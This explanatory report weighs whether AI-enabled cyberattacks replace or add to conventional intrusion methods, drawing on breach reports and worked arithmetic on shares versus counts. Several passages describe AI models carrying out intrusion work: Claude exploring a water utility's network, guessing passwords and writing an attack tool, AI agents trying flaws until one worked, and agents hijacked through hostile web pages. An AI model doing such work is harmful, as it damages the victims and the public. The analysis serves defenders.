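# Will AI-enabled attacks displace conventional intrusion methods or add to them?

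## What would it mean for AI-enabled attacks to displace older ones?

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into a network or device, usually to steal data, extort money, spy or cause damage. Most intruders rely on a few methods that have worked for years: using passwords leaked elsewhere, sending deceptive emails, and exploiting software flaws that the owner never fixed. In the past few years attackers have also gained large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code, and by 2026 they were using them at every stage of their work. An AI-enabled attack is one in which an AI model did work that affected the attack's speed, scale, quality or feasibility. A conventional method is an intrusion method that was in common use before large language models. Whether AI-enabled attacks will displace conventional methods or add to them depends a good deal on what one counts.

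### An ordinary intrusion

In August 2022, nearly four months before the release of ChatGPT, an intruder broke into Advanced, a British company that supplies software to the National Health Service. The timeline comes from the *Penalty Notice* (2025) issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator.

At 20:50 on 2 August the intruder logged in to one of the company's systems through its remote-access software, using a valid username and password. Security specialists call an intruder's way into a network the initial access vector. Investigators never learned where the password came from. Attackers often get passwords by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks the recipient into typing a password into a fake page or opening a malicious file. They also buy stolen passwords or guess them. The ICO faulted how Advanced used multi-factor authentication,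 which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, and makes a stolen password much less useful.

That login opened only part of the network. Five and a half hours later, the intruder probably exploited Zerologon, a flaw in the Windows component that checks users' identities across a company network. This gave the intruder an administrator's powers. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, and Microsoft had released a fix on 11 August 2020. The following month the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-security agency, warned that attackers were using the flaw, but it could still be exploited at Advanced almost two years later.

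Zerologon was by then a known vulnerability, meaning a publicly disclosed flaw that usually has a fix available. Companies can close such flaws through routine maintenance. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, so defenders can only limit the damage.

Over the next day the intruder moved through the company's networks, switched off antivirus software and copied about 19 gigabytes of data. At 02:05 on 4 August, some 29 hours after the first login, the intruder launched ransomware, malicious software that encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. It infected about 395 machines. Criminals often steal the files as well and threaten to publish them. CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, calls this combination "double extortion" in its *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023). Some criminals now skip the encryption and rely only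 on the threat to publish. Advanced's customers, including the NHS 111 telephone service, lost access to its products for 18 to 284 days, and the company paid a penalty of just over £3 million.

A working password and a two-year-old flaw were enough to get in. The Center for Internet Security's *Renew Your Ransomware Defense with CISA's Updated Guidance* gives CISA's list of common entry points, which also includes badly configured internet-facing systems, infections left by earlier malware, and break-ins at suppliers.

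To compare cases like these, specialists use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a "tactic" as the attacker's reason for an action and a "technique" as the way of carrying it out. At Advanced, the intruder's tactics included initial access, privilege escalation (gaining more powers), lateral movement (spreading between machines) and exfiltration (copying data out). An intrusion need not include every tactic or follow a set order. The October edition lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE compiles the catalogue mainly from public reports, so it is a good guide to which techniques exist but a poor one to how often attackers use them.

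### The vector, the labour and the target

The term "AI-enabled attack" describes who or what did the work, so such an attack usually isn't an alternative to phishing or password theft, which are ways in. Any intrusion has a way in (the vector), some labour (by a person, an ordinary script or an AI model) and a target, which may or may not be an AI system. These three can vary independently.

Password guessing is a simple case. A person can type guesses by hand, a script can run through a list, and in January 2026 an AI model did the job during an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The industrial-security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack and described it in *AI in the Breach*. An unknown attacker already inside the office network had set Anthropic's model Claude to explore that network. Claude found a server linked to the utility's industrial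 equipment, read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the login page without success. The attacker's main tool was a 17,000-line program written entirely by Claude, with 49 modules that drew on publicly available techniques. Dragos judged that the model had cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours but had not introduced a new kind of attack.

So the labour changed a great deal, but the attempted way in was a weak password. A US government warning in August 2026 fits the same pattern. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reported that hackers were using an AI-generated exploitation script against an ordinary industrial device common in critical infrastructure.

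MITRE's classification reflects this. In March 2026 it added a technique called *Query Public AI Services* (2026) under reconnaissance, the gathering of information before an attack. The security site Glexia notes that MITRE lists obtaining AI tools under "Obtain Capabilities", alongside other preparations. This puts AI among the things an attacker acquires, much as he might rent a server.

A larger study, Guru, Moix and Klein's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), draws on Anthropic's records of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 actions it recorded matched techniques already in ATT&CK. However, the sample included only accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, so a truly unfamiliar method would have been less likely to appear in it. The finding is good evidence that much AI-enabled activity uses familiar techniques, but weaker evidence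 that all of it does.

Guru and colleagues themselves resist the conclusion that little has changed. The attacker they rated most dangerous, a group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, and dozens of attackers they rated as medium risk used at least as many. The group stood out because its AI model carried out many stages of the attack in sequence and chose the next step itself. ATT&CK had no entry for that at the time, though its October 2026 edition added techniques specific to AI. Their point about labour is fair, since attacks that run themselves can be faster and far more numerous while using the same ways in. Speed alone could be ruinous for a defender who relies on fixing flaws within a month.

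AI creates a more clearly new way to break in when it is the target. Companies now run AI agents, programs that read messages, use other software and act on a person's behalf. An intruder who takes over an agent gains its permissions, according to *Machine Compromise*, an entry in ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The attacker doesn't need to use AI, though. *Develop Capabilities*, another ATLAS entry, gives the example of setting up a website that contains adversarial information, which a person can do by hand.

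Whether an attacker uses AI therefore doesn't determine whether the method is new. A phishing email that an AI model wrote is an AI-enabled attack by a conventional method. A web page that hijacks a company's AI agent is a new method, even if a person made the page without AI. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) sorts the risks from AI agents into three channels: attackers who use agents, agents as targets, and a company's own agents doing harm through poor design or excessive freedom. The third channel involves no intruder, so it falls outside any count of intrusions.

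Zero-days are the hardest case to classify. Larsen (2026) reported in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that a team at Google had for the first time found criminals using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Spies and some criminals used zero-days long before AI, but they were scarce and expensive. If AI made them cheap enough for common criminals, the sensible reading would be that AI labour was causing zero-days to gain on known vulnerabilities as an attack vector. In its assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". Widespread use of cheap zero-days would technically fit that forecast but still change defenders' work considerably.

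### Three outcomes, and why the count matters

AI-enabled attacks would displace older ones if they took over so much of attackers' activity that the older methods declined in absolute numbers. They would supplement older ones if they added attacks while the older methods continued at or above their former level. A third possibility is substitution of labour, in which the method stays the same but AI does work that people or ordinary scripts did before.

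People tend to quote percentages, which makes it easy to mistake new attacks being added to old ones for new attacks replacing old ones. Suppose there are 1,000 intrusions in one year, 950 of them by old methods, and 3,000 a few years later, 2,100 of them by old methods. The old methods' share has dropped from 95% to 70%, but their number has more than doubled, and they account for 1,150 of the 2,000 additional intrusions. If the total had stayed at 1,000, the same 70% share would mean that intrusions by old methods had fallen from 950 to 700.

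| | All intrusions | By old methods | By new methods | Old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Later, if new methods supplement | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 70% |
| Later, if new methods displace | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |

If the total grows by a factor *g* while the old methods' share moves from *s₀* to *s₁*, the number of old-method intrusions changes by a factor of *g* × *s₁*/*s₀*. In the second row, that is 3 × 0.70/0.95, or about 2.2. If the total triples, the old methods' share would have to fall from 95% to below about 32% for the number of old-method intrusions to decline.

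The two later rows would lead a defender to opposite decisions. Suppose these intrusions are spread across 100,000 organisations, each hit at most once. An organisation's chance of an old-method intrusion is about 1 in 105 in the starting year and about 1 in 48 in the supplement row. A measure that stops half of all old-method intrusions, such as faster patching combined with better login checks, prevents 475 in the starting year and 1,050 in the supplement row. Because it prevents more than twice as many intrusions even though old methods make up a smaller share of the total, cutting its budget because of the 70% figure would be a mistake. In the displacement row the same measure prevents 350, and moving some money elsewhere makes sense.

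Shares are useful for other decisions, such as training. In both later rows, a team that investigates break-ins finds the new method in 30% of its cases, up from 5%, so it needs new training either way. The share is a fair guide to what the next case will look like, though the count is better for deciding how much protection is worth buying.

### What would count as evidence

Displacement would appear as a sustained fall in the number of intrusions through a particular conventional vector, such as stolen passwords, in data compiled the same way each year, while a new vector grew among similar attackers and victims. A fall in the old vector's share of intrusions would not be enough on its own. If no new vector grew, defenders may have found a good fix for the old method, or police may have arrested the people who used it. The most convincing sign would be established criminal groups abandoning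 a method that still worked because they had found a better one.

If AI-enabled attacks add to older ones, the number of older attacks should hold steady or rise. But counts also rise when a government requires more victims to report, or when companies get better at noticing break-ins, so an apparent increase in intrusions by older methods might only reflect better reporting or detection. Each method's share of reported intrusions is less affected by this, provided that reporting improves evenly across methods.

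When AI replaces human labour in an attack, the traces are mostly on the attacker's side, which makes the change harder to measure. A victim's logs may show a login with a stolen password but not who, or what, wrote the email that obtained it. MITRE notes that much of attackers' querying of AI services happens out of the target's sight. Better evidence comes from attackers' tools and records, like those investigators recovered in Mexico, and from AI companies' records of their own users. Shorter gaps between the stages of an attack, or more victims per criminal group, may be indirect signs. The 29 hours at Advanced are one point of comparison, but skilled people can also be quick, and one fast intrusion proves little.

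Substitution can happen alongside either of the other outcomes, and it can also raise the number of attacks on its own. Dragos found no sign that the Monterrey attacker had been interested in industrial equipment before Claude picked out the server as a valuable target. If a person had done the exploring, the attempt on the server might never have happened. If such cases multiply, AI will increase the number of intrusions without adding a new method. Someone who sorted incidents only by whether AI was involved would record the same change as AI-enabled attacks displacing older ones.

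## How do intruders get in today?

Nobody keeps a full count of computer intrusions. The usable figures come from companies that investigate break-ins, insure against them or survey the victims. Each company sees only the cases that come to it, so their findings can conflict. In 2026, two of the most quoted annual reports ranked software flaws as the most common way in, while a third had them dropping from first place to fourth.

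### The figures for 2025

The American telecoms company Verizon has the broadest data. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarises the company's Data Breach Investigations Report, covers more than 31,000 security incidents supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. More than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, meaning that someone unauthorised obtained data. The web page for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) dates the incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025.

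Verizon ranks entry methods across 19,905 breaches in which how the attacker got in is known, excluding those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. Attackers exploited a software flaw in 31% of these breaches, used phishing in 16%, abused credentials such as passwords in 13%, and used pretexting in 6%. Pretexting means inventing a situation to deceive someone in a live exchange, often a phone call.

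The year before, exploitation stood at 20% and credential abuse at 22%, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Part of the fall in credential abuse is relabelling, because Verizon now counts pretexting as a separate vector. If all 6 points of pretexting had previously been counted as credential abuse, the like-for-like fall would be from 22% to 19%, so the real fall is between 3 and 9 points. The split does not explain the 11-point rise in exploitation.

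Verizon also examined more breaches than ever this time, and a 69% increase over the previous year's total would have kept the number of credential-abuse breaches level. But the total depends partly on who contributes data, so Verizon's counts are a poor guide to whether any method is in absolute decline.

*M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, spent in 2025 investigating targeted attacks. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32%. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, came second at 11%, while email phishing fell from 14% to 6%.

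*The State of Ransomware 2026*, a report by the British security company Sophos, draws on a survey of 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries, conducted between January and March 2026. Their organisations had 100 to 5,000 employees, and all had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous twelve months. Respondents blamed malicious email for 26% of attacks, phishing for 24%, compromised credentials for 23% and exploited flaws for 18%, down from 32% a year earlier.

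The other series comes from Sophos's own investigators. *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 cases from the same twelve months that Verizon covers. Exploited flaws and brute-force password guessing were each the root cause in 16% of cases, and phishing in 6%. The largest group, 42%, is a catch-all for cases in which the attacker had working credentials but nobody could establish how they got them.

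| Series | Who is counted | Period | Software flaws | Stolen or guessed credentials | Deceiving people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 19,905 breaches, all kinds of organisation | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | 31% | 13% | 22% |
| Mandiant | Targeted attacks that it investigated | Jan – Dec 2025 | 32% | 10% at most | 17% |
| Sophos, survey | 2,158 ransomware victims | Twelve months to early 2026 | 18% | 29% | 50% |
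| Sophos, casework | 661 cases, mostly smaller firms | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | 16% | 58% | 6% |

The last two columns combine related categories, such as voice and email phishing in Mandiant's data. Mandiant's figure for credentials is given as at most 10% because the third-ranked vector in its data had 10%.

### Why the figures disagree

The 14-point gap between the two Sophos surveys in the figure for exploited flaws is too large to be chance. With 3,400 respondents in one survey and 2,158 in the next, sampling error would account for two or three points. Victims' faulty memories are unlikely to explain the gap, because Sophos's investigators worked from forensic evidence and also found exploitation at its lowest since 2021.

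The kind of victim explains a good part of the gap between Sophos's 16% for exploitation and Verizon's 31%. Among the organisations in Sophos's cases, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half had 250 or fewer. Verizon's own figure for small and medium-sized businesses is 26%. Exploitation is also more common in groups that face more espionage. In healthcare, finance and small business, espionage was a motive in at most 3% of Verizon's breaches, and exploitation accounted for 20% to 26%. In education, manufacturing, retail and public administration, espionage was a motive in 15% to 33%, and exploitation accounted for 34% to 42%. This is only a correlation across seven overlapping groups, but it fits Mandiant's caseload, where the share of espionage groups doubled to 16% in 2025. A set of cases made up largely of small firms and ordinary criminals should therefore show exploitation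 in the twenties, so something else must also be lowering Sophos's figure.

One possible explanation is the services that investigators sell. Sophos recently let customers hire its responders by the hour, which made it affordable to investigate small incidents. Cases of business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over a company mailbox to commit fraud, then rose fourfold, and Sophos suspects the new service is the reason. Most of these cases involved stolen Microsoft 365 accounts, so they raised the share of cases that began with stolen credentials and lowered the share that began with software flaws. This could have happened even if attackers had not changed their methods.

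A single flaw can also change the figures substantially. Sophos confirmed the exact flaw used in 52 cases, and about 35 of those involved the same flaw in SonicWall firewalls. If those firewalls had been more secure, or less common among Sophos's customers, exploitation would have appeared even rarer.

In some cases, nobody knows how the intruders got in. Sophos found that firewalls often keep their logs for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) described intruders who stayed hidden for nearly 400 days in networks whose owners kept logs for 90, so the evidence of entry was long gone. Verizon leaves unknown vectors out of its ranking, while Sophos puts its partly known cases into "compromised credentials" and keeps them in the total. Dropping that category from Sophos's casework would raise exploitation from 16% to about 28%, close to Verizon's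 31%. This overcorrects, since Sophos does know that the attackers in those cases had working credentials, and Verizon would presumably count many of them as credential abuse. Still, the choice of how to count these cases could change exploitation's share by up to 12 points, nearly as much as the whole drop in the survey.

Surveys are also limited because managers answer for the whole organisation, while investigators examine the specific point of entry. Among survey respondents who blamed stolen credentials, 97% said they had some form of multi-factor authentication at the time. Sophos's investigators found it missing where it mattered in 59% of their cases. Sophos attributes the difference to coverage, since cloud accounts often had the extra check while remote-access systems, firewall consoles and older applications did not. Both answers can therefore be honest. Managers' answers about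 the root cause of an attack may be just as approximate.

The companies also define their categories differently. In a ClickFix attack, a fake error page persuades an employee to paste and run the attacker's command. An investigator could reasonably classify this as phishing or malware, or as "prior compromise" if a second gang later took over the machine. Mandiant uses that last category, but Sophos's survey doesn't. The break-in at Advanced is similarly ambiguous, because a ranking by first step would count only the password, while a tally of all contributing factors would also count the unpatched flaw.

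Rubin (2026), in *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report*, took the broader approach. Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 750 major incidents. Weaknesses in identity, meaning how systems check who someone is, played a material role in nearly 90% of them, and misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage helped the attacker in over 90%. These figures overlap, so they don't necessarily contradict Verizon's 13%.

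On balance, the rise in exploits that Verizon reports deserves more weight as a description of breaches in general, because it is based on far more cases from many kinds of contributor, and Mandiant independently finds nearly the same level. But exploits have ranked first in Mandiant's data for six years, so their move to first place in Verizon's looks less like a sudden change. For a manufacturer with 200 staff and no reason to worry about spies, the Sophos cases are probably the closer match.

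### Twenty-two seconds

In many ransomware attacks, one group breaks into the network and another encrypts the files. The first group gets into many networks through cheap, high-volume methods such as malicious advertisements or ClickFix pages. Mandiant found that this kind of prior compromise was the most common starting point in ransomware cases, at 30%, double the 2024 figure.

In 2022, the median time between the first group's entry and its hand-off to the second group was more than eight hours, because the first group typically sold its access on underground markets. In 2025, the median was 22 seconds. According to Kutscher, the first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware, or a hidden connection for that group to use, during the initial infection, under a deal made beforehand.

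After one gang breaks in, a second can enter almost at once, but it usually waits before acting, so the hand-off time is not how long a company has before serious damage. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found that in cases from the summer of 2026, ransomware or extortion followed a ClickFix foothold by two to three weeks. A security team that treats a minor malware alert as urgent can therefore still act before the second gang does. Mandiant attributes the faster hand-off to closer cooperation between gangs, so a faster attack is not in itself proof that AI was behind it.

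The hand-off also makes the rankings harder to interpret. The category "prior compromise" is based on who was there before, not how they got in, and in a third of ransomware cases that label may hide an original deception or stolen password. Tracing each case back one more step could help, but the first infection often looks too trivial for anyone to have kept the records.

### Has the mix moved since the spring of 2026?

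The annual reports all miss the months that matter most here. Verizon's data ends before the arrival of Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted access to in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data also predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and Verizon attributes the rise in exploitation to slow patching instead. For later months, we have to rely on quarterly reports, which come out sooner but are rougher.

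Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, reports on the cases its responders handle. In July, Palmer (2026), in *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks*, reported that phishing was the main way in during Talos's second quarter, featuring in over half of cases. At the end of October, Johnson (2026), in *IR trends Q3 2026*, reported that phishing had fallen to slightly over a third of cases in the third quarter, just ahead of exploitation of internet-facing applications at a third. A swing of 15 points or more in three months may reflect the volatility of quarterly data as much as a change in attackers' methods.

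Hackmageddon's *Q3 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026), one analyst's log of 588 incidents, also lists exploitation of internet-facing applications as the most common way in, at 30.4%. Such a log over-represents publicised attacks, so it probably undercounts quiet ones.

Beazley Security, owned by the insurer Beazley, has the most useful figures because it reports both each method's share of cases and the change in total incidents. Among ransomware cases where investigators could determine the way in, exploitation rose from 14% to 28% and stolen credentials fell from 67% to 47%. Malware, mostly delivered through ClickFix, accounted for 19%. Clients reported 38% more ransomware incidents than in the previous quarter.

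Those figures allow the calculation that matters for displacement. Set the second quarter's total at 100, and assume that investigators could identify the way in equally often in both quarters:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All ransomware cases | 100 | 138 |
| Began with stolen credentials | 67 | 65 |
| Began with an exploited flaw | 14 | 39 |
| Began another way | 19 | 34 |

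Stolen credentials' share of intrusions fell by 20 percentage points, but the number of intrusions using them barely changed. Nearly all the growth in intrusions came from other methods, with exploited flaws accounting for two-thirds of it. The data cover only one insurer's clients over two quarters, and a change in the number of clients would distort them, but in this sample other methods supplemented stolen credentials rather than displacing them. Stolen credentials and exploited flaws are both conventional methods.

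AI may well have contributed to the jump. Beazley Security counted almost 37,000 newly published software flaws in the third quarter, nearly 80% more than in the second, and says that software makers are using AI to find faults in their own code faster than ever. Each fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, and customers can't install every fix promptly. In one of the firm's cases, AI agents carried out most of the intrusion and tried several flaws on their own until one let them in. But one case is weak evidence that AI caused the doubling. Attackers have always ignored most known flaws, and Rosendahl (2026) cautions in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that discovering flaws is not the same as exploiting them.

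The autumn figures don't show a break with 2025. Three separate sources put exploitation at 28%, 30% and a third, roughly where Verizon and Mandiant had it the year before. Most likely, exploitation is rising again among ransomware gangs, who had been relying heavily on passwords, while the broad mix of methods has barely changed. However, gangs named 2,798 victims on their leak sites in the third quarter, 66% more than a year earlier. These sites list only the victims that gangs choose to advertise, so they are a crude measure, but if ransomware as a whole grew that much, an old method would have to lose 40% of its share before the number of attacks using it fell.

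### What holds across the series

Sources rank exploitation first, fourth or roughly level with password guessing, so a single report is weak evidence that one vector has "overtaken" another. But the list of main vectors hardly changes. Software flaws, stolen or guessed credentials, and deception account for about two-thirds of Verizon's breaches, about 80% of Sophos's casework and nearly all of its survey.

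Exploiting vulnerabilities is the most common way in for every sector and region that Verizon breaks out, though its share ranges from 20% in healthcare to 47% in one of the four world regions. Identity weaknesses appear just as consistently among the factors that help intruders at any stage of an attack. According to Johnson, Chinese state hackers who broke into telecoms companies used valid credentials together with a flaw published in 2023, and found networks that relied on passwords alone.

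Attackers are changing how they deceive people, at least at larger organisations. Mandiant saw phone calls overtake emails, Verizon now counts pretexting separately, and Talos's responders encountered numerous attackers who posed as the victim's IT help desk and persuaded staff to grant remote access. Kutscher attributes the change to automated filters, which have become better at stopping malicious emails but can't stop a phone call. In Verizon's figures for simulated attacks, the median rate at which people fell for voice and text lures was 40% higher than for email, though that rests on only 35 campaigns. The shift is far from general, as smaller ransomware victims still mostly blame email.

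None of the leading vectors in any of these series is an AI system. AI does appear in Talos's summer cases, partly as something to steal. In one case, malware hidden in a doctored application searched a Mac for the owner's login details for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Although the target was new, the attacker got in by a conventional method, persuading someone to install the application.

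## How fast have new attack techniques spread?

Few people had seen a ClickFix page before the spring of 2024. By the summer of 2026, the ransomware cases that Beazley Security saw regularly began with one. Ransomware itself took about 24 years to go from its first known case to a mass crime.

The table compares seven techniques, two of which spread widely and then collapsed.

| Technique | First known use | Wide use | Measured share | What carried it |
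|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | December 1989 | From 2013 | 13% of Mandiant's cases, 2025 | Bitcoin, rented software |
| Extortion over stolen data by ransomware gangs | November 2019 | Most large gangs by about the end of 2021 | 16% of Mandiant's cases, 2025 | Leak sites |
| Voice phishing | Decades ago | 2022 to 2025 | 11% of Mandiant's known entry points, 2025 | Cloud services, help desks |
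| ClickFix | Spring 2024 | 2025 | At most 19% of one insurer's ransomware cases, summer 2026 | Gangs that specialise in access |
| A single newly disclosed flaw | Shortly before or after the fix | Half its peak after about 2.5 months | Varies by flaw | Published attack code |
| Mining cryptocurrency in web browsers | September 2017 | Within months | Collapsed by March 2019 | One ready-made service |
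| Cobalt Strike's Beacon | After 2012 | By 2020 | 28% in 2021, 2% in 2025 | Pirated copies |

### Techniques that caught on

In December 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, posted about 20,000 floppy disks labelled as information about AIDS. After a number of restarts, the program made the computer's files unusable and demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Popp had the essential idea of ransomware but no good way to collect the money, since cheques sent to Panama were slow and police could trace them. Ransomware stayed marginal until September 2013, when the makers of a program called CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in Bitcoin. Developers then began renting ransomware to other criminals for a cut of the ransom, so the renters needed no programming skill.

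Ransomware gangs added data theft to their attacks far more quickly. In November 2019 a gang called Maze published files it had stolen from Allied Universal, an American security-guard company that had not paid the ransom. Until then, a victim with good backups could restore its systems and ignore the demand. Other gangs opened leak sites within months, and in mid-2020 Maze began listing rival gangs' victims on its own site. Maze shut down that November, but other gangs kept using its method. It was easy to copy because the gangs already had access to their victims' networks and could reach the files.

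Attackers were still using ransomware without threats over stolen data six years after Maze. According to Kutscher, 23% of Mandiant's cases in 2025 involved extortion. Attackers combined ransomware with threats over stolen data in 6% of all cases and relied on stolen data alone in 10%. The remaining cases, about 7% of the total and 30% of those involving extortion, had ransomware but no such threat.

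ClickFix spread faster still. The attacker tricks the victim into running a command, so the attack needs neither a software flaw nor an attachment that a mail filter might catch. By October 2024, criminals were using imitation Google Meet pages that showed a fake microphone fault, and others had adapted the trick for Macs, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. During 2025, Google's analysts identified dozens of groups using ClickFix, most notably gangs that break into many networks and pass the access on. Its share of intrusions is hard to estimate because Mandiant groups it with several other methods in an "other" category, which makes up 13% of known entry points.

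The recent rise of voice phishing is a revival, since criminals were talking people out of passwords by telephone before the web existed. Kutscher describes one group, active since at least early 2022, that rang company help desks, posed as employees and asked for password resets. In the first half of 2025, another group persuaded staff to approve a doctored version of a business application, which gave the group the company's data. When a company keeps its data in cloud services, a single approval can expose much of it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that voice phishing was the most common method in the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, at 23%.

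Email phishing meanwhile fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Email and voice phishing together made up 17% in 2025, the same share as email alone in 2023. This looks like voice phishing replacing some email phishing, and it is the closest example of displacement in this set. But these are shares of a changing total, and Mandiant changed its categories in 2025 to separate live conversations from messages. Both methods are also conventional.

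### Techniques that stalled or fell back

In September 2017 a service called Coinhive offered website owners a script that used visitors' computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Criminals planted the script on other people's sites, a practice known as cryptojacking. They didn't have to negotiate ransoms, and victims often noticed nothing. During 2018 several security companies reported that mining had overtaken ransomware. But the income depended on Monero's price, which fell by more than 80% within about a year, and Coinhive closed in March 2019. Mining on hijacked servers continued because servers run all day, unlike browser tabs, which soon close. Kutscher lists a campaign in the winter of 2025–26 that paired a newly disclosed flaw with XMRig, a common mining program.

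Beacon is a hidden remote-control program that comes with Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for testing companies' defences. Criminals and spies used pirated copies, and for five years it was the malware that Mandiant saw most often. Its share rose from 24% in 2020 to 28% in 2021, then fell every year, to 2% in 2025. Its popularity had made detecting it a priority for defenders. Yet backdoors, the wider class of malware that includes Beacon, still made up 36% of the malware families that Mandiant saw in 2025. A decline in one tool therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are abandoning the technique behind it.

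A third forecast also failed. In October 2024, matthewnichols (2024) expected the use of zero-days to keep growing, in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum. Of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, attackers had used 97 before a fix was available. But Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and saw a levelling-off between 60 and 100 a year. Those counts stop before the AI models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about future zero-day use, but they do suggest caution about extrapolating from one striking year.

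### How techniques pass between attackers

Zadig (2016), in *Understanding the Impact of Hacker Innovation upon IS Security Countermeasures*, studied how innovations spread through four hacker communities. The innovations included Havij, a point-and-click tool for attacking website databases; Bitcoin; and Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Those who had developed an innovation or introduced it to the group drove its adoption, along with senior members and tutorial writers. Members were more likely to adopt an innovation that suited their needs, was simple enough to use and improved their standing in the group.

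Members of these communities taught one another, and a ransomware gang may care more about money than standing, but the roles are still easy to recognise today. A security researcher who publishes proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration that a flaw is real, unintentionally does the tutorial writer's job. *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, from the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, describes even unsophisticated attackers combining such code with search tools like Shodan to attack large parts of the internet within hours. Flashpoint also examined leaked chat logs from the ransomware gang Black Basta. Its members had discussed 65 flaws, and 54 of them were already on lists of flaws that attackers were known to use, so this successful gang mostly followed others.

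Attackers don't always adopt published exploit code quickly. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) lists nine flaws from 2018 and 2019 that attackers apparently used within two days of the code's release. But Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of code and the start of attacks for flaws disclosed in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers used one flaw from that year, in a payment plug-in for online shops, the day after code appeared. They took almost three months to use another with nearly the same severity score, in Fortinet's network devices, because turning the code into a practical attack was much harder. This fits Zadig's finding about complexity.

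Renting and buying let attackers benefit from techniques they never learn. A ransomware crew that takes over a victim from a ClickFix gang, for example, doesn't need to know how to run ClickFix. Code also spreads between groups. Akira, the ransomware that was the second most common malware Mandiant saw in 2025, shares some code with the ransomware of Conti, a gang whose source code leaked in 2022.

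A high count can also come from one very active group. The malware that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 was used in a single campaign against Oracle's business software, and the technique had not spread to anyone else.

### Time to exploit

For software flaws, the usual measure of speed is time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure or fix and its first use in attacks. Published figures have fallen sharply, but they measure different things.

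Flashpoint measures the average number of days from public disclosure of a flaw to its first observed exploitation. That average fell from 745 days in 2020 to 518 in 2021, 405 in 2022, 296 in 2023, 115 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Mandiant counts from the day the software maker releases a patch, and its average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch came out. Metrick and colleagues described Mandiant's method in a study of 60 flaws. They used the first reported exploitation they could date, and warned that many first uses go unreported.

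The Zero Day Clock, a public website, uses the median, or middle value. Its median fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025, according to data reproduced in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on EU security law. The fourth series in the table comes from *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre and used only open records.

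| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | Public disclosure | First observed exploitation | Mean of 745 days (2020), 44 (2025) |
| Mandiant, in Kutscher | Patch release | First exploitation | Mean of 63 days (2018), −7 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock, in *Certifying Ghosts* | Disclosure | First trusted exploit | Median of 771 days (2018), 0 (2025) |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Public disclosure | First dated evidence of exploitation | Median of 298 days, all years together |

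The average of minus 7 days from patch to first attack may not describe a typical flaw. If attackers first use 70 flaws 20 days before the patch and another 30 flaws 23 days after it, the average is about minus 7, but no flaw is near that number. If the split were 62 to 38 with the same timing, the average would be about minus 4. So the average can fall because zero-days, the flaws attacked before a patch exists, make up more of the total, even if nobody attacks any faster. In Mandiant's data, the zero-day share rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023.

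A few extreme cases can also greatly raise an average. Metrick and colleagues mention a flaw from 2010 that attackers were first seen using in 2019. In a set of 60 flaws, a single nine-year gap adds about 55 days to the mean. Mandiant's published average for 2023 was five days, but according to prog.world, this left out 15 outliers, and the average with them was 47 days. Release times for working attack code are similarly skewed, and Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* gives a mean of 21 days and a median of three.

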